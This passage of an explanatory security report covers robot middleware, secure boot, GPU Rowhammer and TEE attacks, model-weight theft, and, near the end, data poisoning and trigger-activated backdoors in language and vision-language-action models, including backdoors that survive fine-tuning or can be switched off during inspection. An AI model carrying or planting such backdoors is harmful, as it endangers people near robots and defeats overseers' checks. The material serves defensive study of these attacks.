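The rule is easy to implement, as Unitree's quick repair suggests, but harder to administer, because owners sell robots, employees leave, and universities share one machine among dozens of students. Somebody at the manufacturer must be able to transfer a robot to a new account, and an attacker may try to deceive that person. When the check is missing, the evidence is in the manufacturer's logs, typically as one account requesting keys for many robots, but customers seldom see those logs. A customer can, however, register two robots to two accounts and confirm that neither account can control the other's robot or learn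 anything about it.

### Middleware and networks

In ROS 2, programs use DDS to discover each other automatically and to publish messages, such as camera images or speed commands, under named topics. The default configuration doesn't authenticate publishers, which is convenient in a laboratory but leaves the robot open to the false speed commands that Feng and colleagues describe.

*From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) describes two attacks on Unitree's Go2, a four-legged robot. On one firmware version, Laflamme and a colleague gained root access by sending a program over DDS, which the robot ran without authenticating the sender. On a later version, they reached the same component by altering ready-made actions stored in the owner's phone app. The robot needed to check what it was about to run as well as who had sent it.

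The security extension to DDS supplies the missing authentication in three parts:

- Each program gets a certificate that proves its identity.
- A signed permissions file lists the topics that the program may publish or read.
- Encryption and authentication codes protect the messages from eavesdropping and alteration.

ROS 2 includes tools, called SROS 2, for creating these files, but engineers have to turn the protection on and choose between two modes. In "enforce" mode, a program without valid security files can't start, while in "permissive" mode it starts without protection. Permissive mode helps while a team is writing its permissions, but if nobody changes the setting before delivery, a program with a missing file will run unprotected and the team may not notice.

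Encryption takes processor time and slightly delays each message, which matters most for the fast loops that keep a robot balanced. Keeping permissions up to date as engineers add sensors and programs is a bigger burden. An expired certificate can look like a broken cable, because in both cases images stop arriving. An engineer under pressure may then switch security off to get the robot working and forget to switch it back on. A good way to check that security is working is to start a program that isn't on the permissions list on a test robot's network and confirm that it can't read or publish anything.

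Bridges are a weak point even in a correctly configured network. If the G1's DDS network had required certificates, the bridge would have held a valid one, and the other programs would have accepted whatever it forwarded. The bridge therefore needs its own login and a short list of messages it may pass on. Controlling where the middleware can be reached is also important. GCVE's *CVE-2020-10271* records an older case in which robots from Mobile Industrial Robots exposed their whole ROS control network on every wired and wireless connection, which proper configuration could have prevented.

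Network separation limits the damage when one of these checks fails. Robots get their own network, and a firewall lets them reach only the fleet manager, the manufacturer's servers and any other robots they need to work with. In SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes Industrial Robot Fleets to Hacking*, Vera Mens, who found the PolyScope flaw, says that factory networks are often "flat", meaning that any machine can reach all the others. An attacker who gets into one office computer might then reach every arm in the plant. For customers who can't update at once, Universal Robots recommends separating the arms from business networks and disabling the vulnerable service or, if it's in use, accepting connections only from trusted machines.

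Keeping robots on a separate network takes staff time, and every new cloud feature needs a firewall exception. Staff quickly notice a rule that is too strict because something stops working, but one that is too loose causes no symptoms, so they should regularly test for it by trying to reach a robot from an ordinary office laptop.

The firewall also can't inspect Bluetooth traffic. UniBLEed forced the robot onto a Wi-Fi network that Laflamme controlled, and in the company's records such a robot would appear to have gone offline. An alert for missing robots is therefore also a security measure. After UniPwn, Mayoral-Vilches recommended using isolated Wi-Fi and disabling Bluetooth, but added that owners would have to hack a Unitree robot "to secure it for real".

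### Secure boot and signed updates

Secure boot prevents a robot from starting with altered software. The manufacturer permanently stores a public key, or a fingerprint of it, in the main processor. When the robot starts, code that nobody can change uses that key to check the signature on the first program. That program checks the operating system, which checks the remaining files. If a signature is wrong, the robot stops booting or starts a small recovery system.

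Secure boot would not have prevented either Unitree takeover, because the faulty Bluetooth software was the manufacturer's own and would have carried a valid signature. It would have made it harder for an attacker to keep control, because the program that Makris feared, hidden in the start-up routine, would have failed the signature check at the next restart. The attacker could still break in again until Unitree fixed the Bluetooth flaw. Someone with physical access to the robot can also sometimes induce a hardware fault that makes the processor skip the check.

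A robot's motors can have their own processors, whose firmware also needs protection. Hackaday's *Unitree GO-M8018-6 Motor Reverse Engineering* (2026) describes how Thomas Flayols used a Unitree motor chip's debugging connection to recover the key to its encrypted firmware, then wrote his own firmware. The chip had to store that secret key to decrypt the program. A signature avoids this problem because the chip needs only a public key, which can check signatures but can't create them. The manufacturer must still lock the debugging connection, since anyone who can rewrite the chip can remove the signature check.

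Secure boot gives control of robots' software to whoever holds the manufacturer's private key. If the manufacturer loses the key, it can't issue new software for those robots, and if a thief copies it, the robots will accept the thief's software. Locked connections also make repairs harder, and owners can't fix a robot themselves if the manufacturer ignores them, as Unitree did in 2025. Some computers solve this by letting the owner add a second trusted key in person, and a research robot could do the same.

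A secure boot check that is too strict is easy to notice because the robot doesn't start. But if the factory forgets to turn secure boot on or leaves a test key in place, the robot still works perfectly. Installing a harmlessly altered program on a spare robot can reveal this failure, because the robot should not start.

With signed updates, the robot downloads each release along with a signed description of its version, the robot models it suits and a fingerprint of its contents, and checks all of these before installing anything. The signature lets the robot detect tampering even if an attacker takes over the server that distributes the release, whereas encrypting the download protects it only in transit. The private signing key should therefore be kept off that server, in a device that requires two employees to approve each signature.

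A valid signature doesn't make a release safe, because old releases have valid signatures too. If a G1 running 1.5.5.0 accepted a downgrade to 1.5.2, an attacker who could start an update could bring back the old flaws. Rollback protection keeps a minimum version number in storage that can only count upwards, and rejects any lower version.

This creates a problem when a new release has a fault and the owner urgently wants the old one back. The manufacturer can solve it by giving each release a separate security number, which rises only when a release repairs a serious flaw. Suppose releases A and B have security number 3 and release C has number 4. A robot can go from B back to A, but once it has moved to C it can't return to either. It should raise its stored number only after C has started and passed a self-test, and keep the previous release on a second part of the disk until then. Keeping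 both releases requires more storage, and the manufacturer must judge which repairs are serious enough to rule out going back.

An attacker who can't install an old release may try to keep one in place by blocking downloads. The robot then reports no error and appears up to date. A short-lived signed statement of the latest version exposes the blocking, because the robot can raise an alarm if the statement expires before a new one arrives.

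A faulty update can also do damage without any attacker. The hypothetical company would install each update on two parked robots first and wait a few days before updating the other 198. If the update disables the first two, the rest keep working.

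## Protecting processors and memory

Secure boot and signed updates check software before it runs, but once the program and the model's weights are in memory, the processor normally uses them without checking whether they have changed. Since 2025, researchers have changed the contents of graphics-card memory using programs that had no permission to write to it. Others have recovered secret keys from servers by attaching equipment to the memory. Software attacks mainly threaten the cloud computers that robots and AI agents rely on, because those computers often run programs for several customers at once. Physical attacks are a greater concern for machines that strangers can touch.

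### How Rowhammer flips bits

Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells sit in rows. A chip has to activate a whole row to read any part of it, and each activation slightly disturbs the rows nearby. The charge also leaks away, so the chip refreshes every row many times a second. If a program activates one row often enough between two refreshes, a cell in a neighbouring row can change from 1 to 0 or 0 to 1. Researchers call this effect Rowhammer and have known about it in ordinary computer memory since 2014.

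A chip can prevent these flips by detecting which rows a program activates unusually often and refreshing their neighbours early. Many modern chips are designed to do this, but they can track only a limited number of rows at once, so attackers get past the defence by accessing many other rows as decoys.

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to flip bits this way in the memory of a separate graphics card. They used NVIDIA's RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory that cloud companies also rent out. Flipping a bit took at least 12,300 activations of one row within about 23 milliseconds. Testing four memory banks for 30 hours each produced eight flips in total.

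Eight flips among billions of bits can do serious damage, depending on where they land. The models in the experiment stored each weight as a 16-bit number, in which some bits set the scale and others the fine detail. Changing the top scale bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a weight by 65,536, so 0.01 becomes about 655. One such flip cut the accuracy of ResNet50, an image classifier, from 80.26% to 0.08%, about the same as guessing at random among the test's 1,000 categories. Two other flips landed in fine-detail bits, where they could change a weight by no more than about 6%, and they barely affected accuracy.

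### From one flipped bit to the whole computer

An attack that ruins a model is at least easy to notice. Three attacks published in April 2026 were more serious because they gave the attacker control of the card's memory and then of the host computer.

A graphics card keeps page tables, which list the parts of its memory that each program may use. Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, flipped a bit in their own program's entry so that it pointed to another page table. The program could then edit its own permissions and reach the memory of every other program on the card. Finding a usable bit took about three hours, but the attack itself took less than 20 seconds. The card's software could have prevented it by storing page tables well away from ordinary data, so that a program couldn't flip their bits by repeatedly accessing the rows of memory beside them.

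With this access, the researchers recovered another program's private encryption key in 44 of 1,000 attempts, even though each key stayed in memory for less than a thousandth of a second. They also changed one instruction in a mathematical library that many models use. This reduced the accuracy of five image classifiers from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%, but changed their speed by less than 7%. Checking the weights would not have revealed the attack, because it left them intact. Regularly testing the model on a picture with a known answer would reveal it. The inspection service could use a photograph of a gauge whose reading someone has confirmed.

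After compromising the card, an attacker may try to take over the main computer, or host. A component called the IOMMU limits which parts of the host's memory a device can reach. The other two April attacks, *GDDRHammer* (by Hu, Brown and colleagues) and *GeForge* (by a separate team), took over the host only when the IOMMU was off. The IOMMU is usually off by default, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026).

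GPUBreach worked with the IOMMU enabled. NVIDIA's driver, the host software that manages the card, has to share some memory with it. The driver accepted lengths and positions from this shared memory without checking that they were in range, so a hijacked card could make the driver overwrite protected memory. Lin and colleagues found dozens of places where the driver lacked such checks. They recommend that the driver treat everything from the card as untrusted.

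### What error correction can and cannot repair

In July 2025 NVIDIA advised owners to turn on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra check bits beside the data. On the A6000, one byte of check bits appears to protect each 16 bytes of data, called a word here. Only certain combinations of data and check bits are valid, and any two valid combinations differ in at least four bits. The result of an attack therefore depends on how many bits flip in the same word:

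- After one flip, the word is one bit away from the correct combination and at least three from any other, so the hardware can repair it.
- After two flips, the word may be equally close to several valid combinations. The hardware detects the error but can't tell which bits to change back.
- After three flips, the word may be only one bit away from a wrong combination. The hardware then flips a fourth bit and records a successful repair.

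ECC stopped all the attacks described so far because they produced too few flips for two to land in the same word. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) produced enough by activating the rows next to the target far more often than the decoys. It caused about 377,000 flips per gigabyte on the RTX A5000, compared with 16 for GPUHammer on the A6000.

A rough estimate, which does not come from the GPUThor paper, shows why this defeats ECC. The researchers tested a quarter of a gigabyte on the A5000, which is about 16.8 million words, and found 94,389 flips. If n flips fall independently among N words, the expected number of words with two flips is about:

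n² ÷ 2N = 94,389² ÷ (2 × 16,777,216) ≈ 265

The researchers saw 306. The same formula works fairly well for their other cards:

| Card | Flips found | Double flips expected | Double flips seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A5000 | 94,389 | 265 | 306 |
| RTX A6000 | 57,247 | 49 | 53 |
| RTX A4500 | 18,756 | 10 | 15 |
| RTX A4000 | 18,192 | 10 | 13 |

The estimates are all a little low, probably because flips cluster in weaker parts of the memory. On the A5000, the worst bank had 31,797 flips, and calculating that bank separately raises the estimate from 265 to about 276.

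At GPUHammer's rate, a quarter of a gigabyte would contain only four flips, and the chance that two of them were in the same word would be less than one in two million. The expected number of double flips grows with the square of the number of flips, so 23,600 times as many flips produce more than 500 million times as many double flips. Turning on ECC was good advice in 2025, but within about a year a better attack made it insufficient on cards with the same memory.

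Double bit flips can make a card unusable even if the attacker never gains control. With ECC on, the A6000 crashed about once an hour under attack. If each recovery takes 18 minutes, as it can in a data centre, the card is out of service for nearly a quarter of the day. After nine such errors in one bank, the card reported running out of spare rows, which qualifies it for replacement under NVIDIA's returns policy. The researchers point out that a dishonest owner could use this to get a new card.

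Taking control with ECC on was harder. The A6000 kept running for about 10 milliseconds after it detected a double flip. With the IOMMU off, that was long enough for a program to use the corrupted page table to take over the host. Stopping the program as soon as the card detected the double flip would have prevented this attack. With the IOMMU on, the researchers needed a triple flip, which doesn't crash the card, and they then reused GPUBreach's method of attacking through the driver.

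| Attack | ECC | IOMMU | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | Off | Not relevant | Ruined model |
| GDDRHammer and GeForge | Off | Off | Control of the host |
| GPUBreach | Off | On | Control of the host |
| GPUThor, double flip | On | Off | Control of the host |
| GPUThor, triple flip | On | On | Control of the host |

The last row is the most alarming, but it is based on a single triple flip in four banks. If flips are independent, a whole A6000 would have two or three triple flips, and only some of them would be where an attacker could use them. At the researchers' pace of about a day per bank, testing every bank one at a time would take more than a year. An attacker could find a triple flip early by luck, as the researchers did, but turning on both protections still makes the card much safer than leaving them off.

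### Which cards are affected

The GPUThor paper demonstrates a takeover with ECC on for only one card, the A6000, which the researchers owned. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reported this for four cards. The researchers rented the other three from a cloud company that left ECC off by default and gave them no way to turn it on, which is a warning for customers.

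The results so far for individual cards are:

| Memory type | Cards with flips | Cards without flips |
|---|---|---|
| GDDR6 | RTX 3060, A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | Laptop RTX 3080, A10, L4, L40, Ada-generation workstation cards |
| GDDR6X | None | RTX 4090 |
| HBM2 and HBM2e | None | A30, A100 |

GeForge produced 1,171 bit flips on an RTX 3060 and 202 on an A6000, according to Tom's Hardware.

Finding no flips on a card is weaker evidence than finding some, because Lin and colleagues tested only one gigabyte of memory on most of the cards without flips, using attack patterns they had developed on other cards. The evidence on the A100 comes only from the earlier and much weaker GPUHammer attack. The A10 uses the same processor design as the A5000, and the laptop RTX 3080 uses the same design as the A4000, yet only one card in each pair had flips. The difference therefore probably lies in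 the memory chips and their built-in defences, so a buyer can't judge a card by its processor alone.

This evidence has a gap for robots and vehicles, because GPUHammer, GPUBreach and GPUThor did not include a Jetson, NVIDIA's computer for robots, or any vehicle computer. NVIDIA's 2025 advice to use ECC mentioned Jetson, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*. Older Jetson modules use LPDDR4 memory, and Tom's Hardware reports that NVIDIA is withdrawing some of them early because that memory has become scarce. Lin and colleagues cite laboratory tests in which LPDDR4 cells flipped after as few as 4,800 activations, fewer than the A6000 needed. These results are a good reason to test Jetsons, but they don't prove that an attack on one would work, because a complete computer has defences that a laboratory test can bypass.

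Rowhammer is not an urgent threat to many robots, because an attacker has to run a program on the robot before hammering its memory. On Unitree's G1, an attacker who could do that already had root access through Bluetooth. Rowhammer will matter more once manufacturers repair such flaws, or if they let customers install third-party apps. For the hypothetical warehouse company, the more likely target is the manufacturer's cloud service, where one shared graphics card might serve all 200 robots.

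### Shielded processors and signed statements

A cloud customer worried about the company that runs the servers can use a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of a processor shielded from the rest of the machine, including the operating system and its administrators. The processor encrypts what this area stores in memory, so that other programs, or someone who removes a memory chip, should not be able to read it. Intel and AMD build TEEs into server processors, and NVIDIA offers a version for some data-centre accelerators.

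The customer also needs evidence that a TEE is really there. This evidence comes from attestation, a signed statement from hardware that tells a remote party which software it is running. The warehouse company could use it before sending its photographs to a rented server:

1. The company sends the server a random number, so that nobody can reuse an old answer.
2. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the software in its shielded area.
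3. It signs the fingerprint and the random number with a private key that should never leave the chip.
4. The company checks that the processor's manufacturer vouches for the key, and that the fingerprint matches the software it expects.
5. Only then does it send the photographs and the key to decrypt them.

Secure boot controls which software a machine will start, and attestation gives a remote party evidence of which software it started. Neither a valid signature nor a valid attestation shows that the software is free of flaws.

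### How TEE.fail forged attestations

The procedure depends on the private key staying secret. In *TEE.fail* (October 2025), Chuang, Seto and colleagues recovered such keys from servers with current Intel processors and DDR5, the newest common type of server memory. They placed a small circuit board between a memory module and its socket and recorded the encrypted data as it passed. The equipment cost less than $1,000, within the budget of the weakest attacker in RAND's grades, but using it takes far more skill than an amateur normally has.

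The researchers exploited a property of the encryption without breaking it: the encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result. Suppose one location holds either "yes" or "no", encrypted as 7F and C2. An observer who sees 7F, 7F, C2 knows that the value stayed the same and then changed. If the observer learns the actual value even once, they can decode every later reading.

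This leak is enough to reveal a signing key. Each signature in the scheme that these processors use contains two public numbers, r and s. They satisfy the following equation, in which h is a fingerprint of the message, d is the private key, k is a secret number used only once, and the arithmetic is modulo a fixed large number:

s × k = h + r × d

An attacker cannot solve the equation while both k and d are unknown. But a processor works through k in small pieces, and the researchers recovered those pieces from repeated patterns in the encrypted memory. Once they knew k, they could solve the equation for d.

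With the private key, the researchers could sign an attestation for an unprotected computer that would pass a customer's checks. They also showed that forged attestations could undermine NVIDIA's version, because the customer relies on attestations from both the host processor and the accelerator. A dishonest operator could then run a customer's model outside the shielded area and copy its weights.

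The missing safeguard is a value that changes with every write, so that the same data is encrypted differently each time. Intel's earlier TEEs for personal computers had this, and they also checked that nobody had altered the memory or restored old contents. These protections need extra storage and memory accesses, and the shielded area in those processors was at most a few hundred megabytes. Intel dropped the protections so that the shielded area could grow to the size of a server's memory, which large AI models need.

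### When the attacker can touch the machine

Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope for their TEEs, and AMD said it planned no fix. This position is fair for many customers, because few people could install such a board unnoticed in a data centre with guards, cameras and locked cabinets, and the attacker also needs administrator control of the server. But customers often want a TEE to protect them from the operator, who employs the guards and holds the keys to the cabinets. Those customers still have to trust the operator's staff, which the TEE was supposed to make unnecessary.

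The reply is even weaker for a machine left in a public place, such as a delivery robot, because no guard watches it at night and a thief can take it to a workshop and work on it for weeks. TEE.fail would be hard to repeat on most robots because their memory is usually soldered to the board, so there is no socket for the attack equipment. But soldering only increases the time and skill an attack takes, and a thief has plenty of time. The robot's owner should assume that a capable thief can eventually recover any key stored on it.

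The manufacturer can still limit the harm from a key extracted from a stolen robot by giving each robot its own key, so that the thief can impersonate only that robot. The cloud service should block the robot as soon as the owner reports the theft, and should never let one robot's attestation unlock data or commands for the rest of the fleet. Someone who opens a robot for an hour and puts it back is more dangerous than a thief, because nobody reports a loss and the key keeps working.

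In voltage fault injection, an attacker with physical access briefly lowers the supply voltage at a chosen moment so that the processor makes a mistake, such as skipping a security check. Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021), in *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching*, used this to bypass the boot security of NVIDIA's Tegra X2, a chip found in Tesla's driver-assistance computer and in older Jetson modules. The fault reactivated a factory test program that NVIDIA had disabled in finished products. A detector that resets the chip when the voltage drops would have made this much harder. Designers can also repeat important checks after random delays, so that one well-timed fault is no longer enough.

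CVE-2024-0148 is a flaw in the start-up process of the Jetson AGX Orin that lets a person with physical access run their own code. The UAE Cyber Security Council told owners to install Jetson Linux 36.4.3 to fix it. The flaw has a CVSS score of 7.6, but would have scored 10 if an attack over the internet could have the same effect. Scoring it lower because the attacker needs physical access makes little sense for a robot in a station, where the public can get close to it.

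An attacker may also tamper with a machine before its owner receives it. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden and published in 2014 described how the US National Security Agency intercepted network equipment in transit and added surveillance devices. A repair shop could add such a device to a robot, or unknowingly fit a counterfeit part.

A company can reduce the risk by buying from authorised sellers, recording the serial numbers of important parts and comparing a few circuit boards with photographs of a known good one. Some parts also have their own certificates, which the company can use to verify their identity. But checking a certificate doesn't reveal an extra chip soldered beside a genuine one, and few customers could find a malicious change inside a chip. An interception of this kind takes considerable resources, so most companies should deal with exposed service ports and missing updates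 first.

### Choosing protections

Every graphics-card attack described here requires the attacker to run a program on the card. Someone who only sends photographs to a model can't control the model's memory accesses closely enough to hammer a row of memory. The cheapest protection is therefore to keep untrusted programs off the card. The warehouse company could refuse downloaded models that come with their own GPU code, and AI agents that write and run code should do so on a separate machine that holds no secrets.

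Customers should also ask whether their cloud provider shares cards between companies. If the warehouse company needs only a fifth of a card, renting a whole one might cost about five times as much. The extra cost is hard to justify for reading gauges but reasonable for a service that can send commands to 200 robots. An unshared card keeps other companies' programs off it, but a single compromised program of the company's own could still use the card to gain root access.

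For this reason the card needs both ECC and an active IOMMU. OSG (2026), which pools computing power for American researchers, reports that NVIDIA recommended this combination in August 2026, along with monitoring for errors and reviewing how customers share cards. OSG adds that a driver update alone doesn't fully solve the problem. GPUThor has no CVE, so a company that searches its bill of materials for known CVEs will not find it. ECC slowed AI programs on the A6000 by 3% to 10% and used about 6% of the memory, which most owners can accept.

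Error alarms make ECC more useful. In the GPUThor tests, the A6000 produced up to 1,501 flips an hour. At that rate, an alarm set at 50 corrected errors an hour would have sounded within about two minutes. Preparing a takeover with ECC on took about four days, which gives staff time to respond. But a careful attacker could stay below the limit by hammering more gently, and the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. The alarm should therefore also respond to unexplained restarts and to rows the card has taken out of use.

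Machines in public places need tamper detection. A switch or a fine wire mesh inside the case can detect when somebody opens it, erase the machine's keys and alert the owner. The detector needs a small battery to work while the machine is off, and it will sometimes erase the keys after a hard knock or a legitimate repair. The owner then has to enrol the machine again, which is worth the trouble for a delivery robot but perhaps not for one behind a warehouse fence.

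Newer memory is the most complete remedy for Rowhammer, but also the slowest to arrive. GDDR7 and HBM3 correct some errors inside the memory chip, and researchers have not yet shown a successful attack on graphics cards that use them. But similar correction in DDR5 did not stop Rowhammer on ordinary computers. Counting every row's activations would be a stronger defence, because attackers could no longer use decoys to hide the row they are attacking. Buyers should ask whether a card's memory does this, and meanwhile should not replace a working card that runs only a program they trust.

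## Preventing theft and tampering of the model

A model file usually passes through several companies before it reaches the processor that runs it, and somebody may copy or alter it at each handover. Theft costs the owner the money spent on training and gives an attacker a copy they can use to search for adversarial examples. Tampering is the greater danger to people near a robot, because an altered model can behave normally until an object the attacker has chosen comes into view.

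### From supplier to robot

Suppose the manufacturer of the invented company's 200 warehouse robots wants to add an arm that picks up boxes. It downloads a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The manufacturer fine-tunes the model by continuing its training on recordings from its own robots. It then compresses the model to fit the onboard processor and sends it out as an update.

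| Handover | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Training data to supplier | An outsider plants poisoned examples |
| Supplier to public library | An employee or intruder adds a backdoor before release |
| Library to manufacturer | The file runs hidden code when an engineer opens it |
| Recordings to fine-tuning team | A contractor supplies poisoned recordings |
| Full model to compressed model | Rounding the weights changes the model's behaviour |
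| Manufacturer to robot | An intruder copies or replaces the file on the update server |
| Robot to the public | A thief copies the model or installs an altered one |

Theft can also lead to tampering. *Attack and Defense Landscape of Mobile On-device AI Systems* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker could take the model out of a traffic-sign reader, add a backdoor and put the model back. Checking the model's signature each time the device loads it would stop the altered copy from running, but would not prevent the theft.

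### Copying the file from a captured device

To copy a model's file, a thief needs the device and usually full control of its operating system. Much of the evidence comes from phones, because many phone apps carry their own models. *NeuroDeX* (2025) cites an earlier survey in which 41% of such apps did not protect their models, and researchers could still extract 66% of the protected ones. By these figures, about 80% of the apps exposed their models.

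In *Breaking SafetyCore*, Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) copied the model from a Google service that detects nude images on Android phones. They found it unencrypted among the service's files and used the copy to work out how to alter pictures so that the service misclassified them. Encryption would have hidden the model on the disk, but the software that runs a model needs readable weights, so anyone with full control of the phone can copy them as they load.

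Better hardware keeps the decrypted weights away from the operating system. Tesla's driver-assistance computer downloads its weights in encrypted form and decrypts them only in the accelerator's protected memory. However, Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues found in *Glitching AP4* that an attacker could extract the decryption key through voltage fault injection. About one attempt in 206 succeeded. Once the attacker has done the necessary physical work on the circuit board, they can make 33 attempts a second and succeed about every six seconds.

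The chip's root keys seemed safe, but the weight key was exposed because a security processor held it in memory after decrypting it. Kühnapfel and colleagues recommend key slots, hardware that can use a key without letting software read it. They also found no new protection against this kind of attack since the previous generation of the computer. CCC's *Back in the Driver's Seat*, a talk at a German hacker conference in December 2023, had already described how researchers extracted program code, user data and a device's unique key from Autopilot.

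### Reading weights from a chip's emissions

A processor's timing, power use and radio emissions vary slightly with the numbers it handles. An attacker who knows an input to the model can guess a weight, predict how many bits will change when the chip multiplies the two, and compare the prediction with the measured signal. Thousands of other calculations add too much noise for a single comparison to reveal the weight, but over many inputs the right guess matches the measurements slightly better than the wrong ones. A 16-bit weight has only 65,536 possible values, so a computer can try them all.

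Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023), in *BarraCUDA*, used a probe held close to NVIDIA's Jetson robot computers to recover model parameters. They recovered 9,564 from two layers of an image classifier on a Jetson Nano, and 316 from one layer on the newer Orin Nano. On the Jetson Nano, the measurements took ten days and the calculation took about six minutes per weight. At that rate, a model with five million weights would take one computer 57 years, or 1,000 computers three weeks. The researchers lacked such resources but thought that a well-funded company or a state could afford them.

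In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) reduced the number of measurements needed by combining signals from several calculations that use the same weight. They recovered all 288 weights in one layer of a small network on an Orin Nano. About 10,000 measurements were enough to recover one weight, compared with an average of 300,000 in the earlier study of that board.

The researchers also detected traces of a language model's weights from a metre away, through glass. They ran three tests in which they already knew seven consecutive weights and tried to identify the eighth. The correct value ranked first, fifth and twelfth among 5,106 candidates. Each result took two million measurements, and the researchers do not yet consider the long-range attack practical.

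Neither study copied a whole model, but a thief may not need to. Many companies adapt a public model with LoRA, which changes only a small set of weights, so only those weights are secret.

The attacker also needs to know how the model's layers fit together. In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) recovered this structure, though not the weights, from a Google Edge TPU accelerator with 99.91% accuracy. They needed the device, equipment to scan the chip, and the ability to run their own models on it for comparison. A robot that loads only signed models would make this harder, although an attacker could buy an identical chip and run the comparison models on that.

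Metal shielding should block measurements from a distance, but a thief can remove it. The software can also shuffle the order of the multiplications or mask the numbers with random values. Both methods slow the model down, which is a serious drawback in a robot that must react quickly.

### Training a copy on the model's answers

An attacker can also copy a model without touching the device, through an ordinary customer account. They send the model many inputs, record its answers and train another model to give the same answers. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three other AI companies had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so a limit on each account would have done little to stop them unless it was very strict.

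Some attacks calculate a model's weights from its answers instead of training another model to imitate those answers. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the entire final layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. They used the detailed scores that the service returned for possible next words, a feature OpenAI later restricted.

Owners can make a model harder to copy by limiting queries and returning less detail, but both defences make the service less useful to honest customers. If each of 200 warehouse robots sends 500 photographs a day to a gauge-reading service, the customer receives 100,000 labelled examples a day through ordinary use. A limit strict enough to prevent copying would also stop the inspections. The owner can still withhold the model's confidence scores, look for groups of accounts that send similar queries, and forbid copying in the contract.

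### Why an offline robot can only raise the cost of theft

A robot that must work without a connection has to carry both its encrypted weights and everything needed to decrypt them. A thief who takes the robot has both, so good hardware can only make extracting the weights slower and more expensive. If the key stayed on a server, the owner could withhold it from a stolen robot, but then no robot could start without a connection.

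Unique keys help less against model theft than against impersonation, because every robot in the fleet carries the same weights and a thief has to defeat the protection only once. If that costs $50,000 and training a similar model costs $2 million, the theft is worthwhile. The manufacturer can make theft less worthwhile by keeping its most valuable model on a server and giving the robot a smaller one that can finish simple tasks and stop safely. RAND's benchmark of keeping weights only on servers reflects the same reasoning.

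Another approach is to run a few sensitive layers in a shielded part of the processor and disguise the weights outside it. Such disguises have often failed, and *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) describes how to break one called ArrowCloak.

A watermark can help the owner prove that a model was stolen. The owner trains the model to give unusual answers to a few secret inputs, and another company's model that gives the same answers is probably a copy. *THEMIS* (2025) proposes a way to watermark models that are already on customers' devices.

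### How many poisoned documents are enough

Language models learn from text collected across the web, where anyone can publish. Researchers used to measure poisoning as a percentage of the training data, so larger models seemed safer because an attacker would have to write more. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption and reported the results in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025).

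Researchers trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each poisoned document began with normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random text. The researchers wanted the models to write normally until the phrase appeared, then produce gibberish.

The attack failed with 100 documents, but 250 were enough at every model size. For the largest model, they made up 0.00016% of the training text. Vassilev's figure of 0.001% would mean about 1,500 documents for that model, six times as many as the attack used.

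In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples needed to make a model obey harmful requests hardly changed when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. The robot manufacturer therefore can't rely on diluting a contractor's poisoned recordings with clean ones.

However, producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a backdoor that makes an agent carry out a complicated plan may need more examples. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive the later training that turns a language model into a safe assistant. In a separate test, a backdoor that switched the model's language gradually weakened as they trained the model on more clean text.

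### A backdoor that survives fine-tuning

An attacker who controls the supplier's whole model can choose where to put the backdoor. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Inject Once Survive Later* that ordinary fine-tuning of vision-language-action (VLA) models changed the parts that interpret images and language 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts most involved in movement. They trained a backdoor into the stable parts, using an everyday object such as a blue mug as the trigger, and then fine-tuned the model on clean data as a customer would.

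The backdoor scored 95.3% on one set of simulated tasks and 79.8% on a real robot arm. An older method scored only 31.7% and 36.6% after the same fine-tuning. The score is:

(1 − poisoned model's success with trigger ÷ normal model's success with trigger) × (poisoned model's success without trigger ÷ normal model's success without trigger)

In one task, the real arm had to knock over an object. The poisoned model succeeded in 8% of attempts with the trigger and 44% without it, while the normal model managed 45% and 46%:

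(1 − 8/45) × (44/46) = 78.6%

The score therefore measures how reliably the trigger makes the robot fail, not whether an attacker could direct the arm to hit someone. A failure at a chosen moment could still injure a person if the robot were holding a heavy box. The arm was unreliable even with the normal model, which succeeded in only 29.3% of attempts across three tasks.

The defences that Zhou and colleagues tried in simulation did little. Compressing the images or adding noise left the score above 87%, and resetting a fifth of the model's modules reduced it only to 90.4%. Two studies from November 2026 extend this work. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) reports backdoors in VLA models with only 1% of the training data poisoned, and *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) examines backdoors that can be turned off. If an attacker could turn one off during an inspection, even a test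 with the right trigger might miss it.

### Model files that run code

A weights file needs to contain only numbers and a description of how they are arranged. But PyTorch, a widely used program for building models, has traditionally saved weights with pickle, a Python format that stores instructions for rebuilding objects, and those instructions can call other programs. Opening a malicious file can therefore give an attacker control of an engineer's computer before the model runs, and that computer may hold training data or signing keys.

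Pickle files don't separate data from instructions. The safetensors format does, by storing only the numbers and a short description. PyTorch has blocked risky pickle instructions by default since version 2.6, released in January 2025. Such a filter is weaker protection than a format that holds no instructions, and a flaw in earlier versions of PyTorch, CVE-2025-32434, let malicious files get past the filter.

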